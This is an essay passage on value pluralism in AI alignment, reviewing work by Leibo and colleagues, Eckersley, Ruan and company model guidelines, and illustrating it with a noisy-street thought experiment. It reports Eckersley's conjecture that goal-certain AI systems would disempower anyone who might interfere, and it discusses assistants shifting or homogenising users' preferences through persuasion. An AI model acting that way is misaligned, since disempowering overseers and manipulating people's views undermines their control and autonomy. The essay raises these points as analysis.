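Many people in AI alignment assume that disagreement would disappear if everyone had enough time, information and reasoning ability. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They see it in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on people's idealised wishes. They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

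Leibo and colleagues would rather treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together. Societies already manage disagreement through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. Members of rival parties can pass laws together without coming to share values, as long as they follow the same procedures. On this view, the AI on the street has misidentified the problem. The neighbours need a fair way to decide how loud the music can be, and they can have one while still liking different volumes.

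The researchers propose four design principles. AI systems should take account of their context, communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, systems should keep adapting to feedback, and several overlapping authorities should share control. A comedy-writing assistant, for example, can make jokes that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. A single system that has to suit every setting will tend to be as bland as the least forgiving setting requires.

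Leibo and colleagues go further than they need to when they decline to assume that people will come to agree even on questions of fact. Someone can believe that there is a correct answer about the age of the Earth and still expect people to disagree about religion for ever. They themselves accept that better information might resolve some disagreements.

The evidence they cite also predates persuasive AI. Disagreements have survived education, debate and free inquiry, but they might not survive an AI that talks to everyone every day and benefits when they agree. The researchers respond that feedback about AI systems should come through many decentralised channels that are hard to manipulate. This would help as long as the AI could not influence most of the people giving that feedback at once.

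### An objective that stays uncertain

Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a precise objective. The argument relies on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and in how well people live. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain principles that each seem reasonable.

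The simplest of these theorems comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Suppose a life at welfare level 100 is excellent and a life at level 3 is barely worth living.

1. Start with 100 people at level 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a vast number of people at level 1. The result is no worse, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
2. Give everyone in this larger population level 2 instead. If there are enough people at level 1, this is at least as good, because it removes the inequality and raises most people's welfare.
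3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better, because everybody gains.
4. But the original 100 people with excellent lives were at least as good as any number of people at level 3.

The third population would therefore have to be both better and no better than the original. An AI that maximises total happiness avoids this contradiction by rejecting the fourth principle, so it would accept an enormous population of people at level 3. Learning from human feedback would not solve the problem, because the people giving it hold all four principles.

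Eckersley proposes that the AI instead be uncertain about which outcomes are better. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. In general, if the contradiction has k steps, the AI can't bring every probability of violation below 1/k.

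This uncertainty differs from the kind in Russell's assistance game, where the robot could in principle learn what the person wants. Here, even complete knowledge of people's preferences would not resolve the conflict. If the AI handled the uncertainty by scoring each possible ranking and maximising the weighted average, it would have a single objective again.

Eckersley therefore suggests other rules, such as acting only when one option is clearly more likely than the rest to be best, and otherwise asking people. On the street, an AI that was 60% confident in leaving tastes alone and 40% confident in making them more alike would have to ask the neighbours. Instead of asking, it could do nothing, choose at random or look for a better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

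Eckersley also conjectures that powerful AI systems whose goals are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower anyone who might interfere, while systems with uncertain goals will disempower only those who threaten a wide range of goals. However, people's wants can change without anyone losing power. An AI with uncertain goals that tolerated everyone's choices might still influence what people want through ordinary conversation.

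### Whether people can refuse, leave and change their minds

Keyun Ruan, a researcher at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, would change what counts as welfare. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* defines value as the difference something makes to people's lasting ability to flourish. That ability includes having meaningful options and understanding their consequences, being able to refuse, leave or revise their aims, and having a say in how the systems that shape their choices are run. In Ruan's theory, gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below a minimum level of these freedoms.

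This proposal does not rely on people's approval after an AI has changed them. Believing Bob may be delighted with his conspiracy theories, but Ruan would also want to know whether he could still come across opposing evidence, stop using the AI and change his mind. An AI that had made this harder would have harmed him, even if he was satisfied.

But people who keep these freedoms may still become alike. The three neighbours could all be free to switch off the AI, move house or develop new tastes, and still want the music at 4. Since they are content, they have little reason to use their freedom, so an observer might struggle to tell whether they still have it. Leaving the AI also makes less difference if every other assistant would influence them in the same way.

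Ruan's conditions can conflict as well. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, she chose to limit her own future freedom. If the assistant keeps refusing, she can't easily revise her aim, and if it gives in, it disregards a commitment she made freely. The assistant could compromise by imposing a waiting period, but someone would have to decide how long it should be.

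Ruan deliberately offers no formula and leaves measurement for later work. There is some evidence that training can include something like a minimum standard. Maura Rivero tested a method that combines separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Very low scores count heavily, and raising an already high score counts for less. The resulting model was less harmful without being less helpful. It would be much harder to score whether a person could still change their mind than to score helpfulness or harmlessness.

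### What AI companies say they want

Two developers have published rules that address some of these concerns. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, to influence them only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by leaving out viewpoints.

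These statements describe what the companies intend. Their effect needs separate testing, since even the chatbots that Rahman and colleagues told not to argue for any value briefly shifted people's priorities. A rule against pursuing an agenda doesn't cover influence that nobody intended. To find out whether such rules help, researchers would have to compare people using models trained with the rules to people using otherwise similar models trained without them.

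### The case against plural systems

Giving people different AI systems doesn't remove their conflicts with each other. If the neighbours take turns choosing the volume, setting it to 0, 4 and 8 on successive nights, their total happiness averages −4 a night, compared with 28 if it is always 4. Each gets a perfect evening every third night, but the two who prefer 0 and 8 also get a terrible one. Someone still has to decide whether the fairness of taking turns justifies the lower total.

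Separate assistants could even make people's tastes converge without anyone intending it. Suppose the volume is always the average of the three neighbours' ideal levels, and each neighbour has a loyal assistant. The silence-lover's assistant can help its user by persuading the others to want less music, and the loudest neighbour's assistant can help its user by persuading the others to want more. If both are equally persuasive, their effects on the middle neighbour cancel out. But the silence-lover comes to want more music, the loudest neighbour comes to want less, and all three may end up wanting the volume at 4. A norm against persuading other assistants' users would prevent this, but only if it applied to every assistant on the street.

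Plural systems may also strengthen whoever already speaks for a group. If a religious community shapes its own assistant and 70% of its members favour strict rules, the assistant may enforce those rules on the other 30%, who rely on it too. Overlapping authorities could protect them by guaranteeing a right to use a different system. A distributional model that kept repeating the town's present split of 60%, 30% and 10% might similarly make that split harder to change.

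Having many AI systems doesn't guarantee many influences either, because developers often build many products on the same model, and different models can learn from the same data. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models, which come from rival companies, both became more neutral after learning from WildChat. The researchers think the models probably picked this up from WildChat's replies, which came from an OpenAI model that tended to answer neutrally.

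Competition might also push companies in the same direction. If most users prefer a particular style of assistant, each company has a reason to offer it, and nobody may build one for people with unusual values. Customisation reduces this problem where it is cheap. But many users accept the default, so a few popular defaults could still influence more people than all the alternatives combined.
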